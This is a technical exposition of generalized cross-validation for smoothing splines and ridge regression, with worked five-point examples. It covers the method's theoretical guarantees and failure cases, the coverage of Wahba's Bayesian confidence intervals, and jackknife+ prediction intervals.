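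2. A discrete Fourier transform of the rotated data turns the diagonal matrix into a circulant one, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. All the diagonal entries of a circulant matrix are equal.
3. Neither step changes the trace or the sum of squared residuals. Every leverage is therefore tr A/n, and the total misfit is the same as before.
4. Leave-one-out cross-validation on the transformed data gives exactly the GCV formula.

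Each transformed observation is a mixture of all the original responses, so GCV does not correspond to holding out any actual measurement. In terms of the original points, it is a weighted leave-one-out score in which the squared error at point k has weight

wₖ = [(1 − aₖₖ) / (1 − tr A/n)]².

Points with above-average leverage count for less than they do in ordinary leave-one-out.

### Five points and a prediction at x = 10

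For x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, the least-squares line is ŷ = −0.4 + 1.2x. This line is the smoothest possible spline with m = 2.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out error | GCV weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.25 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.29 | 1.36 |
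| 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.44 |

The training error is 1.6/5 = 0.32. The leave-one-out errors have a mean square of 0.995. The leverages add up to 2, so GCV is 0.32/(1 − 2/5)² = 0.889. The last point provides a check on the shortcut. A line fitted to the other four points predicts 3.5 at x = 4, which is 1.5 below the observed 5.

Suppose the analyst wants a prediction at x = 10, where the line gives 11.6. The three scores use only responses, fitted values and leverages at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they do not measure the error at x = 10. Even if the true relation is a straight line, the variance of the fitted value at x = 10 is σ²(1/5 + 8²/10) = 6.6σ², compared with at most 0.6σ² at the five data points. If the relation bends after x = 4, the error can be any size.

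The scores restrict the prediction very little, as other curves for the same data show. Among cubic smoothing splines, the one with λ ≈ 0.07 has the lowest GCV score. Beyond the last data point, it continues as a straight line, because bending there would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

| Fit | tr A | Training error | Leave-one-out | GCV | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
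| Straight line | 2 | 0.32 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 11.6 |
| Smoothing spline, λ ≈ 0.07 | 3.1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 16.6 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 29.3 |

The spline and the quadratic have nearly the same GCV, but their predictions at 10 differ by almost 13. Only the held-out predictions at the two ends involve any extrapolation, because the remaining points all lie on one side. GCV gives those two errors the smallest weights.

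### What Craven and Wahba proved

The theorem concerns the average squared distance between the spline and the true function at the data points:

R(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f_λ(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

Its expected value over the noise is a squared bias plus σ² tr A²/n. The squared bias usually grows with λ, while the variance term shrinks. Craven and Wahba showed that the expected GCV score is close to E R(λ) + σ², the expected squared error in predicting a fresh response at one of the same data points. The gap between the two is at most h(λ) times E R(λ), where

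h = [2μ₁ + μ₁²/μ₂] / (1 − μ₁)², μ₁ = tr A/n, μ₂ = tr A²/n.

The constant σ² does not affect where the minimum lies. Let λ* be the value that minimises E R, and λ̃ the value that minimises expected GCV. Because the two curves are so close, the error at λ̃ cannot be much worse than the best possible:

E R(λ̃) / E R(λ*) ≤ (1 + h(λ*)) / (1 − h(λ̃)).

For example, suppose tr A = 10 and tr A² = 8 at both values of λ. With 1,000 points, h is 0.033 and the ratio is at most 1.07. With 50 points, h exceeds 1 and the bound no longer limits the ratio.

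The main theorem is that the ratio tends to 1 as the data points fill the interval more densely, provided they follow a fixed density that is continuous and positive everywhere on the interval. If g is a polynomial of degree below m, such as a straight line when m = 2, both minima are at λ = ∞ and the ratio is exactly 1.

The guarantee therefore applies to the average error over the observed points. With 1,000 points, an error of 10 at a single point adds only 0.1 to R, so the theorem does not rule out a large error in a narrow region. The confidence intervals that Wahba later built around the spline therefore need their own analysis. The theorem also does not apply to inputs outside the interval, because adding points inside it provides no data there.

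The theorem also concerns λ̃, the minimiser of the *expected* score, whereas an analyst has one dataset and minimises the score computed from it. Jahn and Kirilin (2025), in *Convergence of generalized cross-validation with applications to ill-posed integral equations*, point out that most convergence results for cross-validation are of this weaker kind. For splines, they credit Speckman and Li with results about the λ an analyst would actually get. Kim and Gu, in *Penalized Least Squares Regression*, write Li's result as

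GCV(λ) = R(λ) + (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ² + a remainder much smaller than R(λ).

The middle term is the same for every λ, so in large samples the GCV curve is the true error curve for that dataset, shifted upwards, and both have their minimum at nearly the same λ. R is still an average over the data points.

Jahn and Kirilin proved a guarantee for GCV in inverse problems, where the measurements are of a transformed version of the unknown function, such as a blurred image or X-ray projections. With high probability, the error in the reconstructed function itself, not only in the fit to the data, is at most a constant times the smallest expected error in the family they study. The constant is explicit but large, although the error in their tomography experiment stayed within a few percent of the optimum. The guarantee assumes that the transformation does not suppress fine detail too strongly, and they suspect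 that GCV fails when the suppression is exponential.

### The simulation

Craven and Wahba tested GCV on three smooth curves with one or more peaks, using 50 points and m = 2. They compared it with two methods that used the true noise variance, Reinsch's rule and an unbiased estimate of E R(λ). The table shows R at the chosen λ divided by the smallest R over all λ.

| Curve | Noise σ | GCV | Unbiased estimate, σ² known | Reinsch's rule, σ² known |
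|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| II | 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| III | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| I | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 2.38 |
| II | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| III | 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| II | 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.97 |

The error with GCV was typically 1.01 to 1.4 times the minimum. GCV did better than Reinsch's rule every time, and better than the unbiased estimate in three of the seven comparisons, although it did not use the noise variance. The λ it chose was close to the best one for estimating the slope of the curve. But with so few datasets, the experiment could easily have missed a failure that occurs once in ten or twenty samples.

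### Ridge regression

Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, applied the same formula to ridge regression. For a matrix X of n cases and p inputs, ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Its smoothing matrix is

A(λ) = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The same bound on the gap between expected GCV and expected error applies here. With a fixed number of inputs p and n cases, it implies that the expected error at λ̃ is at most about 1 + 6p/n times the minimum. With 10 inputs and 1,000 cases, the expected error is at most about 6% above the minimum.

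Golub and colleagues also gave an example where ordinary leave-one-out cannot be used to choose λ. Suppose each case has a non-zero value for only one input, and that input is different for every case. When we leave out case i, the other cases contain no information about its coefficient, so ridge regression sets that coefficient to zero and predicts zero. The leave-one-out error for case i is therefore yᵢ² for every λ. GCV usually still varies with λ here, because the rotation spreads the information about each coefficient over all the transformed cases.

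Golub and colleagues ran a numerical test with 21 cases and 10 inputs that were almost linearly dependent. At the lowest noise level, the λ chosen by GCV gave an error in the fitted means between 1.01 and 1.10 times the minimum in all four runs. With leave-one-out, the error was between 48,000 and 210,000 times the minimum. In one of the noisier runs, leave-one-out was slightly better than GCV, with an error of 1.01 times the minimum against 1.05. They stressed that this was a single example with one design and one set of coefficients.

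The rotation does not always help. Suppose there are as many inputs as cases and ridge regression shrinks every direction in the data equally, so that A(λ) = aI for some number a between 0 and 1. The residuals are then (1 − a)yₖ and the denominator of GCV is (1 − a)², so the score equals the mean of yₖ² for every λ and cannot be used to choose λ. Li (1986), in *Asymptotic Optimality of C_L and Generalized Cross-Validation in Ridge Regression*, shows that GCV is asymptotically optimal when the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the data vary in each direction, are sufficiently unequal relative to their average. Li also constructed a counterexample to show why GCV can otherwise fail. Smoothing splines are a favourable case, because A(λ) keeps a few smooth patterns in the data almost intact and nearly removes the rest.

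### Occasional undersmoothing

Kim and Gu report that GCV can choose a λ that is far too small in up to 10% of cases. This can happen because, as λ approaches zero, the training error and the denominator in the GCV formula both approach zero but their ratio approaches a finite number. In the five-point example this limit is 0.90, well above the minimum of 0.52. With different noise in the data, the limit can be the lowest value on the curve, and the selected spline then passes through every point. Wang (2004), in *The Smoothing Parameter*, warns that this can occur in small samples.

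Kim and Gu's remedy is to multiply the trace by a factor α above 1:

GCV_α(λ) = (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − ŷₖ)² / (1 − α tr A(λ)/n)².

Setting α = 1.4 raises the score by only about 10% for a curve whose trace is a tenth of n, but nearly triples it for a curve whose trace is half of n. The score grows without limit as the trace approaches 71% of n, which keeps a search that starts from smooth curves away from interpolation.

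To choose α, they simulated 100 datasets of 100 points and 100 of 500 points from a sine curve with noise variance 1. A value of 1.4 almost eliminated the worst failures, and values between 1.2 and 1.4 performed best overall. They also tested the correction on surfaces with two inputs and 300 points. The evidence for these values is empirical, so a very different kind of function might need another α.

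Generalized maximum likelihood, an alternative to GCV, treats g as a random draw from a Gaussian process and selects the λ under which the data are most probable. According to Kim and Gu, it never interpolates the data, but in large samples it slightly undersmooths very smooth functions. Wang finds the two methods comparable in moderate samples and GCV better in large ones.

### When there are as many inputs as cases

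The 1979 bounds are useful only if the average leverage is small. Many modern regressions have more inputs (p) than cases (n), and the average leverage may then be close to 1. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, studied ridge regression when p grows in proportion to n. They proved that the difference between the GCV score and Err_XY, the generalisation error of the fitted model, tends to zero uniformly over a range of λ. The λ with the lowest GCV score therefore gives an error that approaches the best achievable in that range. The same holds for leave-one-out.

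This result goes further than the spline theorem in one respect, because Err_XY covers new inputs from the training distribution, not only the inputs in the data. It assumes i.i.d. cases, a linear relation and inputs whose variance neither vanishes nor grows without bound in any direction.

Bates and colleagues proved that, for least squares, the score is independent of Err_XY. The two can still converge on the same value, because this does not require the score to track the small differences in error between fits to different training samples.

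The range of λ includes zero and some negative values. With more inputs than cases and λ = 0, the model fits every response exactly, so the GCV formula becomes 0/0. Its limit as λ approaches zero is still a consistent estimate of the generalisation error. In simulations with 6,000 cases and 12,000 inputs, the GCV and leave-one-out curves stayed very close to the true error. The best λ could be negative or positive, depending on which directions in the inputs carried the signal.

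Two papers from 2026 extend these results:

- Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, allows the true relation to be slightly non-linear, provided that the mean squared departure from the best linear approximation tends to zero. In simulations with 100 cases and between 10 and 4,000 inputs, ridge regression tuned by GCV performed almost as well as with the best possible λ. It also predicted much better than the lasso, but every input had the same true coefficient, which favours ridge regression.
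- Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, add a rate of convergence. The gap between GCV and the generalisation error is of order 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Their bounds require only finite fourth moments of the data.

### Failure for early-stopped gradient descent

Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Stopping early keeps the coefficients small, much as a ridge penalty does. For least squares, the fitted values after any number of steps are linear in the responses, so they have a smoothing matrix from which GCV can be computed. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, proved that GCV is an inconsistent estimate of prediction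 error at almost every stopping time, even when the true relation is linear, the inputs are independent and normal, and the noise is normal. Leave-one-out cross-validation remains consistent along the whole path.

The derivation of the shortcut suggests why. Its first lemma holds because the fit minimises a penalised sum, so a replaced response that already lies on the curve does not change it. An early-stopped fit has not reached a minimum. The replaced response does not lie on the earlier curves along the path, so it influences those steps and changes the final curve. The residual divided by one minus the leverage no longer equals the leave-one-out error, and GCV approximates the wrong quantity.

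The discrepancy between GCV and the true error can be very large when there are more inputs than cases. After long training, the largest remaining residual is in the direction in which the data vary least, and both the numerator and the denominator of GCV come to depend on that direction alone. Their ratio tends to n times the squared component of the responses in that direction, where n is the number of cases. With 3,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, this averages at least 3,000, while the true error stays bounded. In an experiment with 3,000 cases and 6,000 inputs, GCV was far from the true error, while leave-one-out cross-validation was accurate throughout. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani give a different shortcut that reproduces the leave-one-out errors exactly with less computation than refitting.

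### Correlated noise and correlated cases

All the positive results so far assume uncorrelated noise. Suppose instead that the noise terms have a correlation matrix K. On average, training error is then lower than the error on fresh, independent responses at the same points by

2σ² tr(AK)/n.

Without correlation, K is the identity matrix and the gap is 2σ² tr A/n, which is approximately what the denominator of GCV corrects for. When neighbouring points have similar noise, as measurements close together in time or space often do, tr(AK) is usually larger. In the five-point example, if the noise correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, tr(AK) for the straight line is 3.4 instead of 2, so the true gap is about 70% larger than GCV allows for. Leave-one-out has a similar problem because a held-out point's neighbours have much the same noise as the point itself.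 A curve that follows this shared noise predicts the held-out point well, so both scores tend to favour too little smoothing.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, studied the problem for ridge regression with many inputs. In their model, the inputs as well as the noise can be correlated from one case to the next. They showed that ordinary GCV then gives the wrong generalisation error even in very large samples, and so do earlier corrections. Their own correction, CorrGCV, is

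CorrGCV = training error × S × d₁/(d₁ − d₂).

Here d₁ is the average leverage, tr A/n, while S and d₂ also depend on the correlations between cases. If the cases are uncorrelated, S = 1/(1 − d₁) and d₂ = d₁², and the formula reduces to ordinary GCV. In simulated time series whose correlation faded over about 100 time steps, only CorrGCV matched the true error and found the best λ.

CorrGCV requires the inputs and the noise to have the same pattern of correlation across cases, and the analyst must know or estimate that pattern. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) gives a correction for another class of data, in which rotating the inputs does not change their joint distribution. It includes new estimators of the noise variance and the signal-to-noise ratio.

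CorrGCV in its basic form also assumes that the new case is independent of the training data. A near-term forecast violates this assumption and has a lower error than a long-range one. Atanasov and colleagues found that multiplying the CorrGCV estimate by 1 − ρ approximates this lower error well, where ρ is the share of the new input's variance that the training inputs predict. In the simulated series, ρ is about 0.90 five steps after the end of the data, and the error there is about a tenth of the error far in the future. A test on the next few time steps would therefore make long-range forecasts look much too accurate.

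A change in the input distribution cannot be corrected in the same way. GCV and CorrGCV both multiply the training error by a factor computed from the inputs. When the new inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs, the error due to shrinking the coefficients and the error due to noise change by different factors. The right multiplier then depends on the relative sizes of these two errors, and therefore on the unknown coefficients and noise level. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that a GCV-type formula exists only if the new inputs have the same covariance as the old ones and the noise has the same correlations as the inputs.

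## Confidence intervals around a cross-validated spline: right on average, not at each point

GCV selects λ, which determines the curve, but it doesn't measure how far the curve may be from the true function. In 1983 Grace Wahba, one of the inventors of GCV, proposed a confidence interval for the true function at every data point. When the method works, about 95% of the nominal 95% intervals around a fitted spline contain the true value. This is an average over the data points, and coverage at a single point, such as the top of a peak, can be far lower.

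### A prior that turns the spline into a posterior mean

The usual standard error for a straight line works because least squares is unbiased when the relation is linear. A smoothing spline is biased, because the penalty flattens peaks and fills in troughs. An interval that allows only for noise is therefore too narrow. Wahba accounted for this bias with a Bayesian model in which the true function g is random.

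Under the prior, g is the sum of a polynomial of degree below m (a straight line when m = 2) and a Gaussian process. The polynomial's coefficients have unlimited variance. The Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. Its covariance matrix at the data points is bΣ, where the penalty determines Σ and the number b sets the scale. Gu and Wahba explain that setting b = σ²/(nλ) makes the posterior mean of g exactly the smoothing spline with parameter λ.

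The posterior covariance at the data points is σ²A(λ), where A(λ) is the smoothing matrix. Without the polynomial part, the algebra takes two lines:

posterior mean = bΣ(bΣ + σ²I)⁻¹y = Ay

posterior covariance = bΣ − bΣ(bΣ + σ²I)⁻¹bΣ = σ²A.

The posterior variance at point i is thus σ² times the leverage aᵢᵢ. Wahba (2016), in *Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, a set of lecture notes on the method, gives the interval as

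ŷᵢ ± z σ̂ √aᵢᵢ(λ̂), with σ̂² = RSS / tr(I − A(λ̂)).

λ̂ is the value chosen by GCV, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the straight line through the five points in the previous section, RSS is 1.6 and the trace is 3, so σ̂ is 0.73. The interval is 2.0 ± 0.64 at x = 2 and 4.4 ± 1.11 at x = 4, where the leverage is three times as large. With so few points, a multiplier from the t distribution would be more accurate than 1.96. These intervals are for the mean response. A prediction interval for one new response at the same input would use 1 + aᵢᵢ in place of aᵢᵢ.

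The prior is an odd description of the functions people usually smooth, because when m = 2 its random functions are too rough to have a second derivative, and their roughness penalty is infinite. The Bayesian derivation therefore does not show that the intervals will cover a fixed, smooth function 95% of the time. Wahba supported that claim with simulations and a separate argument, which Gu and Wahba describe as partly heuristic.

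### Why the intervals work on average

The argument treats g as fixed and picks one of the n data points at random.

1. The error of the spline at point i is g(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ = bᵢ − δᵢ. The bias bᵢ is the i-th entry of (I − A)g, where g stands for the true values at the data points, and δᵢ is the i-th entry of Aε, the noise that gets through the smoother.
2. The biases add up to zero over the data points, because the penalty does not affect constants. For a point picked at random, the bias is therefore a quantity with mean zero, and its variance is the average squared bias.
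3. The noise part also has a mean of about zero, and its variance is σ² tr A²/n. The total error at the random point then has a variance equal to the average squared error of the spline, and Wahba treats it as approximately normal.
4. At the best λ, the average squared error is close to the average posterior variance, σ² tr A/n. An interval based on the posterior variance therefore has about the right width for a randomly picked point.

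The ratio in step 4 lies between (1 + 1/(4m))(1 − 1/(2m)) and 1, which for cubic splines is between 27/32 and 1. In large samples, the variance due to noise is 1 − 1/(2m) of the posterior variance, or three quarters for cubic splines. At the best λ for a very smooth function, the squared bias adds 1/(4m) of that noise variance, or an eighth. For functions as rough as the prior's own draws, the bias is larger and the ratio reaches 1, as the Bayesian calculation requires. If the pooled errors are normal, a ratio of 27/32 gives an average coverage of 96.7%, so the intervals are slightly too wide for smooth functions.

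All this depends on λ̂ being near its optimum, a condition that the lecture notes mark "IMPORTANT". The posterior variance contains no separate estimate of the bias. At the best λ, the bias is just small enough to fit into the gap between the noise variance and the posterior variance. With more smoothing, the bias grows while the intervals get narrower. For a very smooth function in a large sample, the squared bias of a cubic spline grows like λ² and the variance shrinks like λ^(−1/4), so we can calculate roughly what happens to coverage when σ is known:

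| λ relative to its best value | Average squared error ÷ average posterior variance | Width relative to width at best λ | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 97% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 93% |
| 4 | 2.87 | 0.84 | 75% |

Moderate undersmoothing only makes the intervals wider. But GCV occasionally selects a λ so small that the curve passes through every data point, and then the estimate of σ fails too. As λ approaches zero, RSS shrinks faster than tr(I − A), so σ̂ and the width of the intervals both tend to zero.

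In her notes, Wahba credits Douglas Nychka's 1988 paper with giving the method a firmer foundation. Nychka explained, without needing the prior, that average coverage is accurate because the average posterior variance behaves like a consistent estimate of the average squared error, and squared bias is a modest part of that error. His analysis also allows for choosing λ by cross-validation. In *The Average Posterior Variance of a Smoothing Spline and a Consistent Estimate* (1990), Nychka proved that Wahba's estimate of the average posterior variance, σ̂² tr A/n, converges to a quantity proportional to the expected average squared error.

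The proof goes through GCV, and the formulas show the connection. Dividing σ̂² by 1 − tr A/n gives the GCV score, so

GCV(λ̂) − σ̂² = σ̂² (tr A/n) / (1 − tr A/n),

which is nearly the average posterior variance when tr A/n is small. The GCV score estimates the average squared error plus σ², so subtracting an estimate of σ² leaves roughly the average squared error. The match is only proportional because σ̂² is itself off by an amount comparable to that error.

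### Coverage in simulated data

Wahba's 1983 simulations measured coverage across the function, meaning the share of the n data points at which the interval contained the true curve. That share was around 95%. In the lecture notes' example of five datasets with 100 points each, the intervals contained the true curve at 91, 87, 91, 100 and 100 points.

The mean of these counts is 93.8, close to the target, but their standard deviation is 5.9, compared with about 2.2 if the 100 intervals missed independently. The misses are not independent because a smooth fitted curve that is too low at one point is usually too low at nearby points. An analyst with a single dataset may therefore have a whole stretch of the true curve outside the intervals, or none of it.

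Errors in σ̂ probably contributed. The estimate was between 0.87 and 0.93 in the three datasets with incomplete coverage and just above 1.02 in the other two, so at the same leverage, the intervals were narrower in the first three.

### What happens at a sharp peak

As with regions A and B, good coverage in one place can make up for poor coverage in another. Suppose we fit a cubic spline to 100 equally spaced data points. If we ignore the larger leverages near the ends and measure error in units of the posterior standard deviation, the noise part of the error has a variance of 0.75 everywhere. Suppose the spline is 2 units too low at five points around a sharp peak. The biases must add up to zero, so it is about 0.1 units too high at each of the other 95.

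| | Points | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 5 | 2 too low | 48% |
| Elsewhere | 95 | 0.1 too high | 98% |
| Average | 100 | 0 | 95% |

The average squared error is 0.96 times the posterior variance, which is within the range needed for Wahba's argument. The intervals pass every check based on averages, but at the peak they cover the true curve less than half the time.

The intervals do not widen at the peak, because their width depends on the responses only through λ̂ and σ̂, which are single numbers for the whole curve. The width also depends on the leverage, which is determined by λ̂ and the positions of the data points. Leverage is high where data points are sparse, so the intervals are wider there. If two functions are measured at the same points and have the same λ̂ and σ̂, their intervals match in width at every point, even if one function is flat where the other has a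 spike.

Bias, on the other hand, depends on local curvature. Nychka (1989), in *Smoothing splines as locally weighted averages*, worked out its size for the first-order spline, which penalises the squared slope (m = 1). Away from the ends of the interval, and for small λ in large samples,

expected value of the spline at x − g(x) ≈ λ g″(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the data points. At a peak g″ is negative, so the spline is too low, and doubling the curvature doubles the bias. Nychka expected a similar formula for higher-order splines, with the fourth derivative in place of the second for cubic ones.

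*Inference for Penalized Spline Regression* (Dai, 2017) shows the effect at sharp bends in a simulation. The true function consisted of straight pieces joined by short curves near x = 1 and x = 3. Dai generated 1,000 datasets of 101 equally spaced points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted a penalised spline with 24 knots (the points where its polynomial pieces join) to each. At x = 3.05, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 65.4% of the datasets.

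Dai's intervals allowed only for noise, unlike Wahba's, and Dai chose the smoothing by restricted maximum likelihood, a relative of generalized maximum likelihood, instead of GCV. If the posterior variance is a third larger than the noise variance, as it is for cubic splines in large samples, Wahba's wider intervals would have covered the curve about 76% of the time with the same bias. Dai cites two earlier studies of otherwise flat functions with regions of sharp curvature. Both found the same pattern, with coverage far below the nominal level in those regions and above it elsewhere.

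### Several inputs

An additive model handles several inputs by summing one smooth function of each. In 1993, Gu and Wahba extended the intervals to additive models, including ones with interaction terms that depend on two inputs jointly. They derived the posterior variance of each component separately. In their simulated examples, the intervals for each component had roughly the right coverage across the function.

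They also used the width to decide where to draw a fitted surface, in an example with data on lake acidity as a function of location and calcium concentration. A fitted surface becomes meaningless far from the data, so they proposed drawing it only inside a contour of constant posterior standard deviation. The width suits this purpose well because it depends on the positions of the data.

In 2012 Giampiero Marra and Simon Wood applied Nychka's argument to generalized additive models, which also allow outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no responses. Average coverage in their simulations was close to nominal, except for components that were nearly straight lines. The components can be estimated separately only if each is constrained, usually to average zero over the data. A component estimated as a straight line must then cross zero at a fixed place, where its interval has almost no width,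 so even a small bias there makes the interval miss the true value. Marra and Wood recommended including the uncertainty in the model's overall mean in each component's interval, so that the interval no longer narrows to almost nothing at that point. They also warned that heavy oversmoothing spoils the coverage, for the same reason as with a single curve.

### Credible balls and the variability of GCV

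*Adaptive empirical Bayesian smoothing splines* (Serra and Krivobokova, 2014) studies a different kind of region, a credible ball. The ball contains every function whose root-mean-square distance from the fitted spline is below a radius determined by the posterior distribution. Its coverage is defined for the whole function rather than at individual points.

They chose both λ and the order of the penalty by empirical Bayes, that is, by maximising the probability of the data under the prior. The resulting ball, enlarged by a constant factor, covers the true function with probability tending to 1, and its radius shrinks at the best possible rate. The theorem excludes functions with irregular fine detail that noise would hide. They then kept the radius of the unenlarged ball and moved its centre to a spline tuned by GCV. The moved ball's coverage tends to zero, even for penalty orders at which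 the GCV spline converges at the best rate.

Coverage of a ball is a very sensitive measure, so it can be poor even when GCV loses little accuracy. The squared distance between spline and truth averages the errors at many points, so in large samples it hardly varies from one dataset to the next. Coverage therefore jumps from near zero to near one as the radius goes from slightly below the typical distance to slightly above it. The actual losses in accuracy were often small. In simulations with 1,000 points and two test functions, the GCV spline's average squared error was between 1.03 and 2.5 times that of the empirical Bayes spline, depending on the function and the penalty order. For the ordinary cubic spline, the ratios were 1.15 and 2.5.

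The result does not contradict Wahba's, because the width of her intervals comes from the same spline they surround, and they only have to be right on average across points. But it does show that GCV's λ̂ varies a great deal between datasets, which is a weakness for any interval built on it. In one simulation where the two methods had the same penalty order and similar average λ̂, the variance of λ̂ was 24 times as large under GCV as under the other method.

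### When average coverage is enough, and how to reduce the bias

Gu and Wahba defended intervals that have the right coverage only on average across the points. They accepted, as a trade-off, that such intervals tend to cover too little at sharp peaks or kinks and too much where the curve is smooth. But the intervals are easy to interpret. When they cover about 95% of the points, the edge of the band roughly touches the true curve, so a user without much training can take the band's width as a measure of overall accuracy. A band with a 95% probability of containing the whole curve would be wider and would overstate the typical error.

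This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know how well the whole curve has been estimated, but it doesn't help someone who needs the height of a peak or the depth of a trough. People tend to pick out these features after looking at a fit, and the bias is largest there.

For such uses the analyst has to reduce the bias or allow for it. The simplest way is undersmoothing, in which the analyst keeps the chosen curve but computes the intervals from a second fit with a smaller λ. In Dai's simulation, intervals computed with a twentieth of the original λ had close to 95% coverage everywhere, including at the bends. With a tenth, coverage dipped near x = 3 but stayed above 90%. By the scaling in the table of λ values, cutting λ to a twentieth widens a cubic spline's intervals by about 45%.

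Setting λ to zero also gave good coverage, but the band was very wide and wiggly. This setting was possible only because Dai's spline had 24 knots, since a smoothing spline with a knot at every data point would reproduce the data when λ is zero.

Bias correction instead estimates the bias from the fitted curve and subtracts it. One round was not enough at the sharp bends, because the fitted curve is too flat there and the estimated bias is therefore too small. Five rounds gave about the same coverage as cutting λ to between zero and a tenth of its original value. Dai showed that repeating the correction indefinitely gives the unpenalised fit, so both remedies trade bias for variance in the same way. *A simple bootstrap method for constructing nonparametric confidence bands for functions* (2013) also found that undersmoothing enough for good coverage gives bands with bumps unrelated to the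 true function, and that explicit bias correction has a similar problem.

Pointwise intervals are better developed for local polynomial regression, which fits a low-degree polynomial to the points within a chosen distance (the bandwidth) of x. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) calculated how much coverage an interval loses by ignoring bias when the function is as unfavourable as its assumed smoothness allows. At the bandwidth with the smallest worst-case error, the bias is half a standard deviation and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 92.1% of the time. With a 50% larger bandwidth, coverage falls to 71.9%.

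Robust bias correction subtracts the estimated bias and enlarges the standard error to account for the noise in that estimate. In the simulations in *Coverage Error Optimal Confidence Intervals for Local Polynomial Regression* (2018), it gave better coverage than undersmoothing in almost every case, and its intervals were no wider on average.

Another approach keeps the bandwidth and widens the interval enough to cover the worst possible bias. When that bias is half a standard deviation, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.18, so the interval is only 11% wider. The analyst must state in advance a limit on how sharply the function can bend. Undersmoothing implicitly makes a similar assumption, because any fixed reduction in λ is enough only up to some degree of curvature. The analyst cannot estimate this limit from the data alone, since the function could have a narrow spike between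 two neighbouring data points.

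## Prediction intervals built from cross-validation residuals

Cross-validation produces a held-out residual for every case, but the usual score is only the average loss. An analyst who keeps the separate residuals can build a prediction interval for a new response. These intervals work with any fitting procedure and any noise distribution, whereas Wahba's needed a spline and a well-chosen λ. However, the residual-based intervals guarantee only marginal coverage, and a theorem rules out any useful, equally general guarantee of coverage at each input.

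### The jackknife+ and CV+

Training residuals usually make a prediction interval too narrow, so the jackknife uses leave-one-out residuals instead. Let f₋ᵢ be the model fitted to all n training cases except case i, and let Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| be its absolute error on that case. For an acceptable miss rate α (0.1 for a 90% interval), the jackknife interval is the full model's prediction f(x) plus or minus the k-th smallest Rᵢ, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

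Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, proposed a small change. Their method keeps each residual together with the model that produced it:

1. For each case i, fit the model without that case and record Rᵢ.
2. Use the same model to predict at the new input, which gives f₋ᵢ(x).
3. Compute f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.
4. The upper end of the interval is the k-th smallest of the n values f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. The lower end is the j-th smallest of the n values f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, where j is α(n + 1) rounded down.

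CV+, the K-fold version, replaces f₋ᵢ with the model fitted without the fold that contains case i, so it needs K fits instead of n.

For example, n = 5 for the straight line through the five points used for smoothing splines. An 80% target then gives k = 5 and j = 1, so the interval runs from the lowest value to the highest.

| Case left out | Rᵢ | Prediction at x = 2 | Range at x = 2 | Prediction at x = 10 | Range at x = 10 |
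|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 to 2.80 | 13.00 | 12.00 to 14.00 |
| x = 1 | 0.29 | 1.94 | 1.66 to 2.23 | 11.77 | 11.49 to 12.06 |
| x = 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 to 3.50 | 11.85 | 10.60 to 13.10 |
| x = 3 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1.77 to 2.34 | 11.89 | 11.60 to 12.17 |
| x = 4 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 to 3.20 | 8.90 | 7.40 to 10.40 |
| Jackknife+ | | | 0.2 to 3.5 | | 7.4 to 14.0 |
| Plain jackknife | | | 0.5 to 3.5 | | 10.1 to 13.1 |

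The plain jackknife interval is 3 units wide at both inputs. The jackknife+ interval is 3.3 units wide in the middle of the data and 6.6 at x = 10, where the five lines are farther apart.

### The guarantee and why it holds

If the training cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the order of the training cases does not affect the fit, the jackknife+ interval contains the new response with probability at least 1 − 2α. This guarantee holds without other assumptions about the data or the model. A nominal 90% interval (α = 0.1) is therefore guaranteed at least 80% coverage.

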